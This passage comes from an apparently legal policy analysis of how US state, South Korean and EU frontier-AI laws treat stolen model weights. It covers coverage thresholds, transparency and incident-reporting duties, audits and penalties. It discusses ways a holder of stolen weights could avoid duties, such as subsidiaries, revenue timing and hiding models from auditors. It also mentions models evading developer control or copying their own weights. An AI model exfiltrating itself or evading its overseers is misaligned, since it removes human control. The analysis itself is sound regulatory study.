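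The federal FRONTIER Act bill shows how easily drafters could change the result. Its text, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), closely follows California's definitions but omits the words "the person has used, or intends to use". It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications". That leaves more room for adding A's compute, although one can still read it as referring to compute the entity used itself. The federal wording is weak evidence of what California's legislators meant a year earlier.

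### What a frontier developer has to publish

If B does become a frontier developer, its main publication duty is to post a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can include this information in a longer document, such as the system cards that companies already publish with new models.

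Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protect certain employees who raise concerns, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those reasons allow.

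The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

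None of these documents has to state how much compute went into the model or where the weights came from. After its largest run in Case 3, B could publish a complete and accurate transparency report without revealing that A had done two thirds of the training.

### A frontier developer with a stolen model

In **Case 4**, B is a frontier developer because of a model it trained itself. Most of the duties above refer to "its" frontier models, and B could argue that A's model is not one of them. "Its" might mean the models B trained, the models it owns or the models it has. Only the last meaning clearly includes a stolen copy.

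The transparency report requirement does not raise that problem. A frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and the clause does not say "its". The omission may be deliberate, since the legislature used the possessive in the neighbouring provisions on incidents and internal use. A's model is a frontier model and B is a frontier developer, so if B puts the model on sale, the only remaining question is whether the model is new.

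If A never released the model, it is new under any reading. If A already sells it, B can argue that an unmodified copy of a known model is neither new nor substantially modified. It is probably better to treat a model as new when each developer first deploys it, because the report is about the service as much as the model. A person using B's version needs B's contact details and terms of use, which A's report would not supply. This reading would also require a cloud company that trains its own frontier models to file a second report if it hosts a rival's, but the extra work would be small.

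A frontier developer that deploys a stolen model probably must publish a transparency report, and clearly must if the model was unreleased. If B only uses the model internally, it does not have to publish one. If B is large and deploys the model, it must also summarise its risk assessments under its own framework. B could try to argue that its framework does not cover A's model, so there is nothing to summarise, but a system card without that summary would attract attention.

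B might avoid the question by moving the weights to a new subsidiary that has never trained a frontier model. The subsidiary would not be a frontier developer, and the Act's rule on affiliates applies only to revenue. A court might disregard an arrangement that existed only to evade the law, but the definitions do not prevent one. SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities in certain such cases, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

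Employees could be a more likely source of information. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer at B who knew that the company was running A's model without safeguards could qualify. In Case 1 or Case 2, B would not be a frontier developer, so the engineer would be protected only by California's general whistleblower law.

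### Catastrophic risk and the developer's own conduct

The definition of catastrophic risk is similarly limited. It covers foreseeable and material risks only where "a frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

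Suppose B in Case 1 plans to use A's model to make a biological weapon. B is not a frontier developer, so the danger from B's own use of the model is not in itself a catastrophic risk under the Act. It might still count because A developed the model and stored the weights. If it was foreseeable that poor storage would lead to a theft and then to an attack, A's conduct may have materially contributed to the risk. Because the Act includes the word "storage", A's assessment of catastrophic risk covers the security of the weights before anyone steals them.

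In Case 4 the definition does cover B's own conduct, because B is a frontier developer and the definition refers to its storage or use of "a frontier model", whoever trained it. Whether B has a duty to manage the risk is less certain. That duty belongs to a framework covering "the large frontier developer's frontier models", so it again depends on what counts as B's model, which is disputed.

### Penalties only for large companies

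SB 53 places duties on both large and smaller frontier developers, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or does not follow its own framework.

A thief that had just started a business would therefore face no penalty under SB 53 at first, even with the largest run in Case 3. Suppose B has no affiliates, begins selling the modified model in March 2027 and earns 600 million dollars by December. SB 53 counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, and B had none in 2026, so it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. Until then it could ignore the transparency report without risking a penalty under the act. The Attorney General might try California's general unfair competition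 law, which treats breaches of other statutes as unlawful business practices, but this would be an indirect way to enforce a rule for which the legislature set no penalty.

SB 1047 capped penalties for serious violations, such as one causing bodily harm, at 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations. For A's model, those caps would be about $21 million and $63 million. The bill also let the Attorney General seek an injunction, which would have mattered more against a thief with little money. SB 53's penalty section does not provide for injunctions, although employees can seek one against retaliation.

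The first public dispute under the Act was about whether a company had followed its own safety plan. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without the extra precautions that OpenAI's framework required. The group argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked the degree of autonomy that required them. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's minimum as little more than adopting a safety plan of one's choice and communicating honestly about it. Penalties could reach millions of dollars, according to Fortune, though at a million dollars per violation that would take several violations. Outsiders could make the allegation only because OpenAI had published a framework, whereas B, in Cases 1 and 2, would have no plan to compare with its conduct.

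California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two more bills. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems and models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. Such an audit might uncover a stolen model if the auditor asked where the weights came from. But nothing in the CBS News report suggests that either law widens SB 53's definition of a frontier developer.

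### The review due by January 2027

SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department cannot change the definitions itself. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) summarises an earlier draft that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model, but the final law contains no such power. If the state decides that holders of stolen models should have duties, the legislature will have to amend the Act.

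The California Department of Technology must consider how early and how easily people can tell whether a definition covers them, and whether parties other than the developer can verify coverage. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the Department invited comments on all three definitions but promised to review only those that arrived before 1 June 2026. In August, the State of California's register of agency reports showed no report filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In November, Ziosi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, still listed which companies the law should cover among the design choices facing California.

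The present definition depends on both a model's training compute and who trained it, and when a model has been stolen, outsiders can check the first much more easily than the second. If B sells access to A's model, an outsider can estimate its training compute from test scores, and the estimate would be above 10^26 even with Epoch AI's average error. The outsider could therefore be fairly confident that B is selling a frontier model. Test scores cannot show whether B trained it, and an investigator would need training logs, chip rental records or a confession to establish that.

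A definition based on deployment would be easier to check in Case 2, since anyone can see who is offering a service. It would not help in Case 1, where nobody outside B knows that the copy exists. The Act leaves a little room for such a definition, because the Department must consider whether people can know their status before they begin "to train or deploy" a model.

Its instructions also make the Department unlikely to recommend covering holders. Under them, "frontier developer" should apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". B may have a frontier model, but copying it does not make B a developer at the frontier. The Department must also align with any definition in federal law, so far as this fits the Act's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its present definitions, the Department would have a reason to keep a test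 based on training.

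## New York, Illinois and South Korea, 2025 and 2026

New York's legislature passed its own compute law in June 2025, three months before California adopted SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the New York bill had a rule for someone who takes over a model that another person trained. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, known as the RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment removed the rule and replaced the bill's original text with one very close to California's. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

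### The buyer who becomes the developer

The June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), placed its duties on a "large developer", meaning a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over 100 million dollars on compute for training such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and over 100 million dollars of compute to train, at published cloud prices. A's model, at about 210 million dollars, meets both thresholds, and so does B's copy. But B is not a large developer in Cases 1 and 2, because it has spent nothing on training, and avoiding that expense is also what makes theft attractive.

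The definition of a large developer also covered sales. If a person "transfers full intellectual property rights of the frontier model to another person", including the right to resell it, and keeps none of those rights, the recipient becomes the large developer and takes on all the duties. A company that bought A's model from a liquidator would have been responsible for it from the day of the sale, even if the company had never trained a model. The same buyer has no duties under SB 53.

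B could not have become a large developer this way. Breaking into A's systems gives B the files but no rights in them, and A keeps every right it had. If B then sells the weights to another company, C, then C gets no rights either, because B has none to pass on. Even a settlement in which A licensed the model to B would not have been enough, because a developer that licenses a model normally keeps the right to sell it to others.

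The clause would also have been hard to apply to theft, because it transfers the duties from one person to another. That works after a sale, when the seller no longer has the model. After a theft, both A and B have it. If B counted as the recipient, A could have argued that it was no longer responsible for a model it was still selling.

### Distilled models and money spent

The June bill also covered models that someone makes by distilling a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than five million dollars. At Heim and Koessler's price of 70 million dollars per 10^26 operations, that is

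(5 / 70) × 10^26 ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations.

So if B used answers from A's model to train a smaller one of similar ability, and used 10^25 operations to do it, the smaller model would legally have been a frontier model. The European Commission's counting rules, by contrast, mostly leave the original model's training compute out of the smaller model's total. B would have spent only about $7 million, however, far below the $100 million threshold for a large developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that the distillation clause brought in more models, while the cost threshold kept the number of developers down.

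In **Case 3**, the same arithmetic puts the cost of B's three training runs at about $1.4 million, $35 million and $105 million. Only the largest passes the spending test, by $5 million. These estimates are probably too low, but the true cost would have to be almost three times as high for the middle run to pass.

In **Case 4**, B is already a large developer because of its own model. The June bill required "the large developer of such frontier model" to write and publish a safety protocol before anyone deployed the model. For A's model, that developer was A. The bill also banned any large developer from deploying any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included using the model oneself, with exceptions for such things as training and testing. B could therefore have run A's model privately without publishing anything about it, unless doing so created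 an unreasonable risk of, for example, a biological attack that killed a hundred people.

### What the amendment removed

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) dropped most of these provisions.

| | Bill of June 2025 | Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Money | Over $100 million of compute for the model, and over $100 million in total for the developer | No compute-cost test; heavier duties above $500 million of annual revenue |
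| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million of compute | Covered only if they pass 10^26 themselves |
| Buyer of all rights in a model | Becomes the large developer | No rule |
| Private use of a model | Counts as deploying it | Does not count |
| Deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No rule |
| Statement of the developer's identity and owners | None | Required of large frontier developers |
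| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's new definition of a frontier developer copies SB 53's, including the requirement that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. B's position in Cases 1 to 3 is therefore the same as in California, where on the better reading only its largest training run makes it a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reaches the same result for honest businesses, advising that companies that only use, deploy, license or host other people's models are not frontier developers. The definition does not treat companies that host a model without permission differently, so B benefits too.

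Now that the cost tests are gone, a firm that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is covered even if the training cost very little. If B steals A's model and trains it further, what B paid for the compute no longer matters.

### Whether "deployed, or operating" covers a holder

Both versions cover a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. Read alone, those words might cover a holder. Even if B did not develop A's model, B deploys it in Case 2, and it is operating on B's machines in Case 1.

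However, the sentence begins with "This article shall only apply to", so it can exclude models from the act but cannot extend the act to more people. The act still places each duty on a developer. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also treats the words as a limit on the act's reach, and suggests that they could help it survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade.

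The clause could even add to A's duties, because it does not specify who has to be operating the model. Suppose A keeps its model out of New York and B runs the stolen copy on a server in Manhattan. If "frontier model" means the design rather than each copy, A's model is now operating partly in New York, and the act applies to A because of what B did. A court could avoid this by treating B's copy as a separate model, but then the act would apply to a model whose only operator has no duties.

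### A statement about owners, not models

The amendment's main addition to California's approach is a register. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and major owners. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if this information changes materially or if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

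That last phrase is the closest remaining equivalent to the June bill's transfer clause, but it does not make the buyer responsible. Theft does not trigger it, because A still owns the model after B copies it.

In **Case 4**, B needs a current statement to operate A's model in New York, even if B only uses the model internally, because the duty covers "a frontier model" and not just B's own. But B will normally have filed a statement already for the model it trained, and the statement's listed contents do not include which models a company has. The office decides what information the statement must contain and can consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask every large frontier developer to list the frontier models it holds and where they came from.

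The penalty for not filing is worded more loosely. It applies if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure filed "as required by this section". B in Case 2 is a person and is deploying A's model, so a state lawyer could try to seek 1,000 dollars a day from it. The attempt would probably fail, because only large frontier developers have to file and B has therefore not missed a required filing. The act also never defines a "large frontier model", which looks like a drafting error for a large frontier developer's model, and courts are generally reluctant to base a penalty on such an error.

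### Illinois and the auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or starts to, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. Like the federal FRONTIER Act bill, it leaves out California's phrase about what the person has used. In **Case 3**, that omission makes it easier to argue that A's compute should be added to B's. But "using computing power" most naturally refers to the power B uses when it trains, and B's two smaller runs use less than 10^26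 operations. B should still win the argument, though it is closer than in California.

B faces no audit in Cases 1 and 2 because it trains nothing. The audit could find a stolen model only if B is a large frontier developer for some other reason, as it may be in Case 4.

Such a developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary to check compliance with Section 10 of the Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as an audit of the developer's AI framework, but Section 10 also covers transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. An auditor could come across A's model in several ways. B must publish a transparency report for any new frontier model it deploys, and an auditor checking for missing reports would start from a list of what B has on sale, which would include A's model if B were selling it. The framework must also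 cover how B protects unreleased weights, so an auditor might ask where B stores its weights and who can open them, and find two terabytes of weights for which B has no training records.

None of this requires the auditor to look for stolen models. The audit report has to cover compliance, departures from the rules, internal controls, the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. It doesn't have to state where any model came from, and the Act does not require an auditor who suspects theft to tell anyone outside the company. B chooses and pays the auditor, although it is not allowed to tie the payment to the findings. It can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes. If B's managers know about the theft, they can leave A's model off the list or keep it in a subsidiary that trains no models.

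The audit is therefore more likely to work when the managers do not know about the stolen weights. An engineer who brought A's weights from a previous job and put them on a company server would have little control over what the auditor sees. If the auditor found them, the company would have to decide what to do, and its lawyers would presumably point out that knowingly possessing a stolen trade secret is a crime.

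B can also become subject to the audit requirement by training the stolen model heavily. The fast-growing firm from the California example, which did the largest run in Case 3, would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and have to retain an auditor from 90 days later, at the end of March. Its only frontier model would be mostly A's work. Training records would show the auditor a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations that started from existing weights, and it would be difficult to assess the model's risks competently without asking about those weights.

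### South Korea's two kinds of operator

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires an "AI business operator" to manage the risks of an AI system whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree, to monitor safety incidents, and to send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The decree sets the level at 10^26 floating-point operations. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the figure as operations per second, but the Act counts the total used in training, and the US International Trade Administration also gives a total. To be covered, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of a widespread and significant effect on life, safety or fundamental rights. A's model would probably meet all three conditions today, although a copy that B kept for several years could stop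 being state of the art.

The term "AI business operator" includes firms that have never trained a model. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a Korean law firm's newsletter on the Act and the content industry, explains that the term covers both developers, such as Naver and OpenAI, and businesses that offer products or services using a developer's AI. Its example of the second group is Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on AI models. Read by itself, Article 32 could therefore apply to B in **Case 2**, because B sells a service that runs on A's model. No American compute law in force has wording that comes as close to covering B.

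The first of two obstacles is that, in Shin & Kim's account of the definition, the AI must be something a developer "provided", and A did not provide B with anything. B's argument would be strongest for a model A had never released. If A already sells the model, one can fairly say that B is using AI that A provides, even though B stole its copy. Eichen describes the same category as using AI "obtained either directly or indirectly from a developer", which would more easily cover a thief.

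The ministry's interpretation is the more serious obstacle. According to Eichen, the decree and the ministry's guidelines put the safety duties on the developer that trained the system, and on a business further down the chain only if it substantially modifies the system. On this view, B has no safety duties for selling an exact copy of a system that A already sells for similar purposes. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* ranks them last, below the Act, the decree and the ministry's notices.

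"Substantially modifies" is also a broad term. Eichen's examples include fine-tuning that changes a system's risk profile, combining it with AI for a sensitive use such as hiring or lending, and changing the deployment environment in a way that expands the system's use. None of these depends on how much compute B uses. If B fine-tunes A's model to remove its safeguards, B plausibly becomes responsible for it, even if the fine-tuning takes far fewer than the 2 × 10^24 operations of the smallest run in Case 3. And if A kept the model for its own researchers while B opens it to the public, B has arguably expanded its use without changing the weights. That would bring some versions of Case 2 within the ministry's narrower reading as well.

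B would then have to submit documentation of its safety measures within three months of determining that the model meets the criteria, and report safety incidents within 24 hours. B could not avoid these duties by running its servers abroad, because the Act covers foreign businesses whose systems may affect users in South Korea. In **Case 1**, if B only experiments with the model, it provides no service and is outside the Act.

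The ministry can inspect a business and order it to correct a breach, but the highest fine is only 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for the first year. The details may also change. In *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), dated 24 August, the software trade group BSA commented on the ministry's draft notice on how to comply with Article 32 and asked the ministry to postpone the notice until work on revising the Act was finished.

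## What the developer must report when its weights are taken

A thief has good reason not to report the theft, so a regulator will usually learn about a stolen model from the victim. In the running example, the victim is developer A, which has duties under most of the laws above because it trained the model. Whether it must report the theft depends on how each law defines an incident. Some definitions cover a theft that makes serious harm more likely, while others cover it only after someone has died or been injured. California replaced a broad definition with a narrow one in September 2025, and New York did the same six months later.

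### The possession question in the 2023 order

The 2023 US executive order required developers to report who owned and possessed the weights of dual-use foundation models, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. If a developer knew who held a stolen copy, an honest answer about possession would have had to include that holder. The order set no deadline for reporting a theft.

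Under the rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, the government might have waited months for that answer, because the Bureau would have asked about weights only after a quarterly notification. Suppose A discovers the theft on 20 April, a few days after its spring notification. Its next notification is due on 15 July, and A then has 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions, so the Bureau might first read about B in mid-August. If A has no large training run under way or planned by July, the Bureau might not ask it any questions.

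### Theft under SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which the governor vetoed, came close to making theft reportable in itself. It listed the theft, accidental release and escape of weights, and unauthorised access to them, among its "artificial intelligence safety incidents", but covered only an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm".

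A's model would have easily met this condition, because B has full control of a frontier model and can train away its safeguards. A developer that lost an old model, weaker than freely downloadable ones, could have argued that the theft made no difference to the risk. Either developer could have judged whether the condition was met as soon as it found the theft, without waiting to see what the thief did.

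A would have had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning facts that made it reasonable to believe one had happened. The duty covered incidents affecting A's own model and any derivatives A controlled. B's copy was a derivative that A did not control, so A would have had to report the theft but arguably not what B later did with the copy.

SB 1047's percentage fines covered violations that caused a theft of property. The bill required developers to have reasonable protections in place before training began, including against "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-resourced attackers, often states, that try to stay inside a network for a long time. If A lacked these protections and B stole its model, A's violation arguably caused a theft of property, so the state could have fined A even though A was the victim.

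### How the harm condition entered SB 53

SB 53 began with a broader rule than SB 1047. As amended on 8 July 2025, it counted any unauthorised access to a foundation model's weights as a critical safety incident, along with any unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying the weights out of the developer's systems). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this version in its analysis of 16 July. The draft already required actual harm for loss of control of a model to count as an incident, but it did not require harm for theft. Developers would have had 15 days to report an incident to the Attorney General.

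The committee thought 15 days might be too slow in an emergency, since New York's bill allowed only 72 hours. It also doubted that the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an imminent threat. Its example was a developer discovering that its model had helped someone make a biological weapon. Wiener agreed to also require a report to law enforcement within 24 hours.

The harm condition was added to the bill on 5 September, a week before the Assembly passed it, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. From then on, the bill required developers to report the theft of weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury".

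There is little public explanation for this change. In a September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but did not say who had objected to the clause on weights. In a letter printed in the analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained about the 15-day deadline because a company may not know all the facts by then, but they did not object to reporting thefts. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked why individual edits were made, Wiener's office said it was unable to answer.

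Legislators had a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording, which set no minimum level of seriousness. An engineer who opened a file of weights without permission would have caused a critical safety incident, even if the file never left the building. But requiring an injury excludes nearly all the serious cases as well as the trivial ones. Legislators could instead have used SB 1047's test of increased risk, or limited the clause to weights that had left the developer's control.

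Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that theft matters even before anyone is hurt, because whoever fully controls a stolen model can train away any safeguards it still has. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called the exfiltration of weights a "huge, huge red flag" because the theft makes later injuries possible. The critics are right about this, because a report is most useful between the theft and the first attack, when the authorities might still find the copy or prepare for its use. SB 53 requires no report in that period.

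### Deadlines that start after an injury

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

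The 24-hour rule works poorly for theft. It applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk", and a theft is not a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt. Suppose A learns that B has stolen the weights and is about to use them to attack a hospital. The weights clause, read literally, does not require A to report this, because nobody has been hurt yet. After the attack, A would have to report within 24 hours if more people were in danger. The rule made better sense in July, when theft alone counted as an incident. A court could rely on the Act's instruction on liberal construction to require a report before the attack, but it would have to disregard the words "results in". In practice, most companies would surely call the police anyway.

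A also has to find out that its model was involved. If B runs the copy on its own machines, A has no record of how B uses it. The injured people may not know that an AI model was involved, and investigators who do know may not be able to tell whose model it was. Even if A finds out, it could argue that B's attack, rather than the theft, caused the injury. That argument should fail if B could not have carried out the attack without the weights, but it gives A's lawyers a reason to delay reporting.

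Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts as a critical safety incident. If B used A's model for a cyberattack that caused two billion dollars of damage but hurt nobody, A might have to report it, but only if the attack met the rest of the definition, including a contribution from A's own conduct.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions in the state's Labor Code define the same term more widely. There, the theft of weights also counts if it leads to "damage to, or loss of, property". Arguably, every theft of weights meets this test, since the owner loses the secrecy that made them valuable. But the wider definition only helps to decide which employees are protected, and it creates no duty to report.

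Suppose a security engineer at A discovers the theft and A's managers decide to tell no one. If the theft has caused no injury, their silence does not violate SB 53's reporting rule. The engineer could still go to the Attorney General with legal protection, for example on the ground that A's poor storage of the weights creates a catastrophic risk.

Anyone else may also report a critical safety incident, but the Office of Emergency Services must review only developers' reports. A report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Reports are exempt from public records requests, which removes one common reason not to report.

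### New York's shorter clock

New York's June 2025 bill followed SB 1047's approach and covered the theft or escape of a model where this gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The sponsor's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. *From Transparency to Oversight*, a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick from before the amendment, lists the compromise or release of weights among the incidents a developer must report within 72 hours.

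The amendment of March 2026 replaced this with California's definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration now counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline, which runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Developers report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services and must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours if there is imminent danger.

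New York gives developers 72 hours to report and California gives them 15 days, but the difference matters less for stolen weights because both periods begin only after someone has been hurt. New York's office has the power to add reporting requirements and could perhaps use it to cover thefts that have injured nobody. A developer would probably object that the legislature had just removed that duty and that an agency cannot restore it.

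### Five days under the EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of models with systemic risk, and A is one if it supplies its model in the EU. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act's definition of a serious incident again depends on harm, and lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A theft of weights could arguably count as serious harm to A's property, but the definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, which doesn't describe the copying of files well.

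The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is clearer. Providers can sign this voluntary document to show how they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and expressly includes the exfiltration of a model's parameters, whether an outsider copies them or the model copies itself. The five days start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the deadline applies even if no one is hurt. The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

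The strictest current deadline for reporting stolen weights depends on a voluntary commitment by the companies that signed the Code. Most of the largest Western developers have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55, but it could argue that a theft without further harm falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, which the Code cannot widen.

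| Law | When A must report the taking of its weights | Deadline | Recipient | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | If it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Attorney General | 10% of the training compute cost, then 30%, for serious violations |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Always | 15 days | Attorney General | Not yet set |
| SB 53 as enacted | If it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
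| New York, bill of June 2025 | If there is demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | State authorities | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York as amended in 2026 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours, plus 24 hours for imminent danger | Department of Financial Services, plus law enforcement | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |
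| EU AI Act, Article 55 | If it leads to one of the listed harms | Without undue delay | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | None of its own |

Suppose A has signed the Code and discovers on 1 March 2027 that B has copied its weights. A must report to the AI Office by 6 March, and under SB 1047 A would have had to tell California's Attorney General by 4 March. The laws now in force do not require A to report the theft to California or New York at this point. In September B uses the model in an attack that injures several people, and on 10 September the police tell A that its model was involved. If the danger has passed, A's report is due in New York on 13 September and in California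 on 25 September, more than six months after A discovered the theft.

### Protecting the weights

Several of these laws also require the developer to guard against theft, whether or not anyone gets hurt. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework that covers "unreleased model weights", which should include the weights of a closed model already on sale, since selling access does not release the weights. SB 53 sets no minimum security standard and only holds the company to its own framework.

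A's framework can partly make up for the harm condition. If A promises in it to tell the state about any theft of weights, A has to keep that promise, and staying silent would violate SB 53 even if the thief had hurt nobody. But a company can avoid this duty by leaving the promise out.

New York and Illinois have similar rules on weights, and Illinois's outside audits will cover them from 2028.

The EU does set a general standard in Article 55, which requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the Code, a company has to state which kinds of attackers its security can resist, including outsiders and its own staff. It must also keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt those weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. A company is exempt if its model is less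 capable than one whose weights are freely available, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### The known leaks and break-ins

The two best-known leaks of weights involved models far below any current threshold. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its training compute was about

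6 × (6.5 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is one-eighteenth of the European threshold and about 1/180 of the American one. If the same leak happened today, none of the laws in the table would require Meta to report it. SB 53 only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models, and the leak would not count as one unless it led to an injury.

The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed a few days later that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mistral had built the model by training Meta's Llama 2 further, and Llama 2's largest version, with 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens, took about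 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Mistral did not publish its own share. To bring the total to 10^25, it would have needed

10^25 / (6 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 2.4 × 10^13 tokens,

or 24 trillion, of which Llama 2's training accounts for only two. Mistral finished the work about ten weeks after Llama 2 came out, so it is very unlikely to have trained on another 22 trillion. This leak, too, would not have to be reported today.

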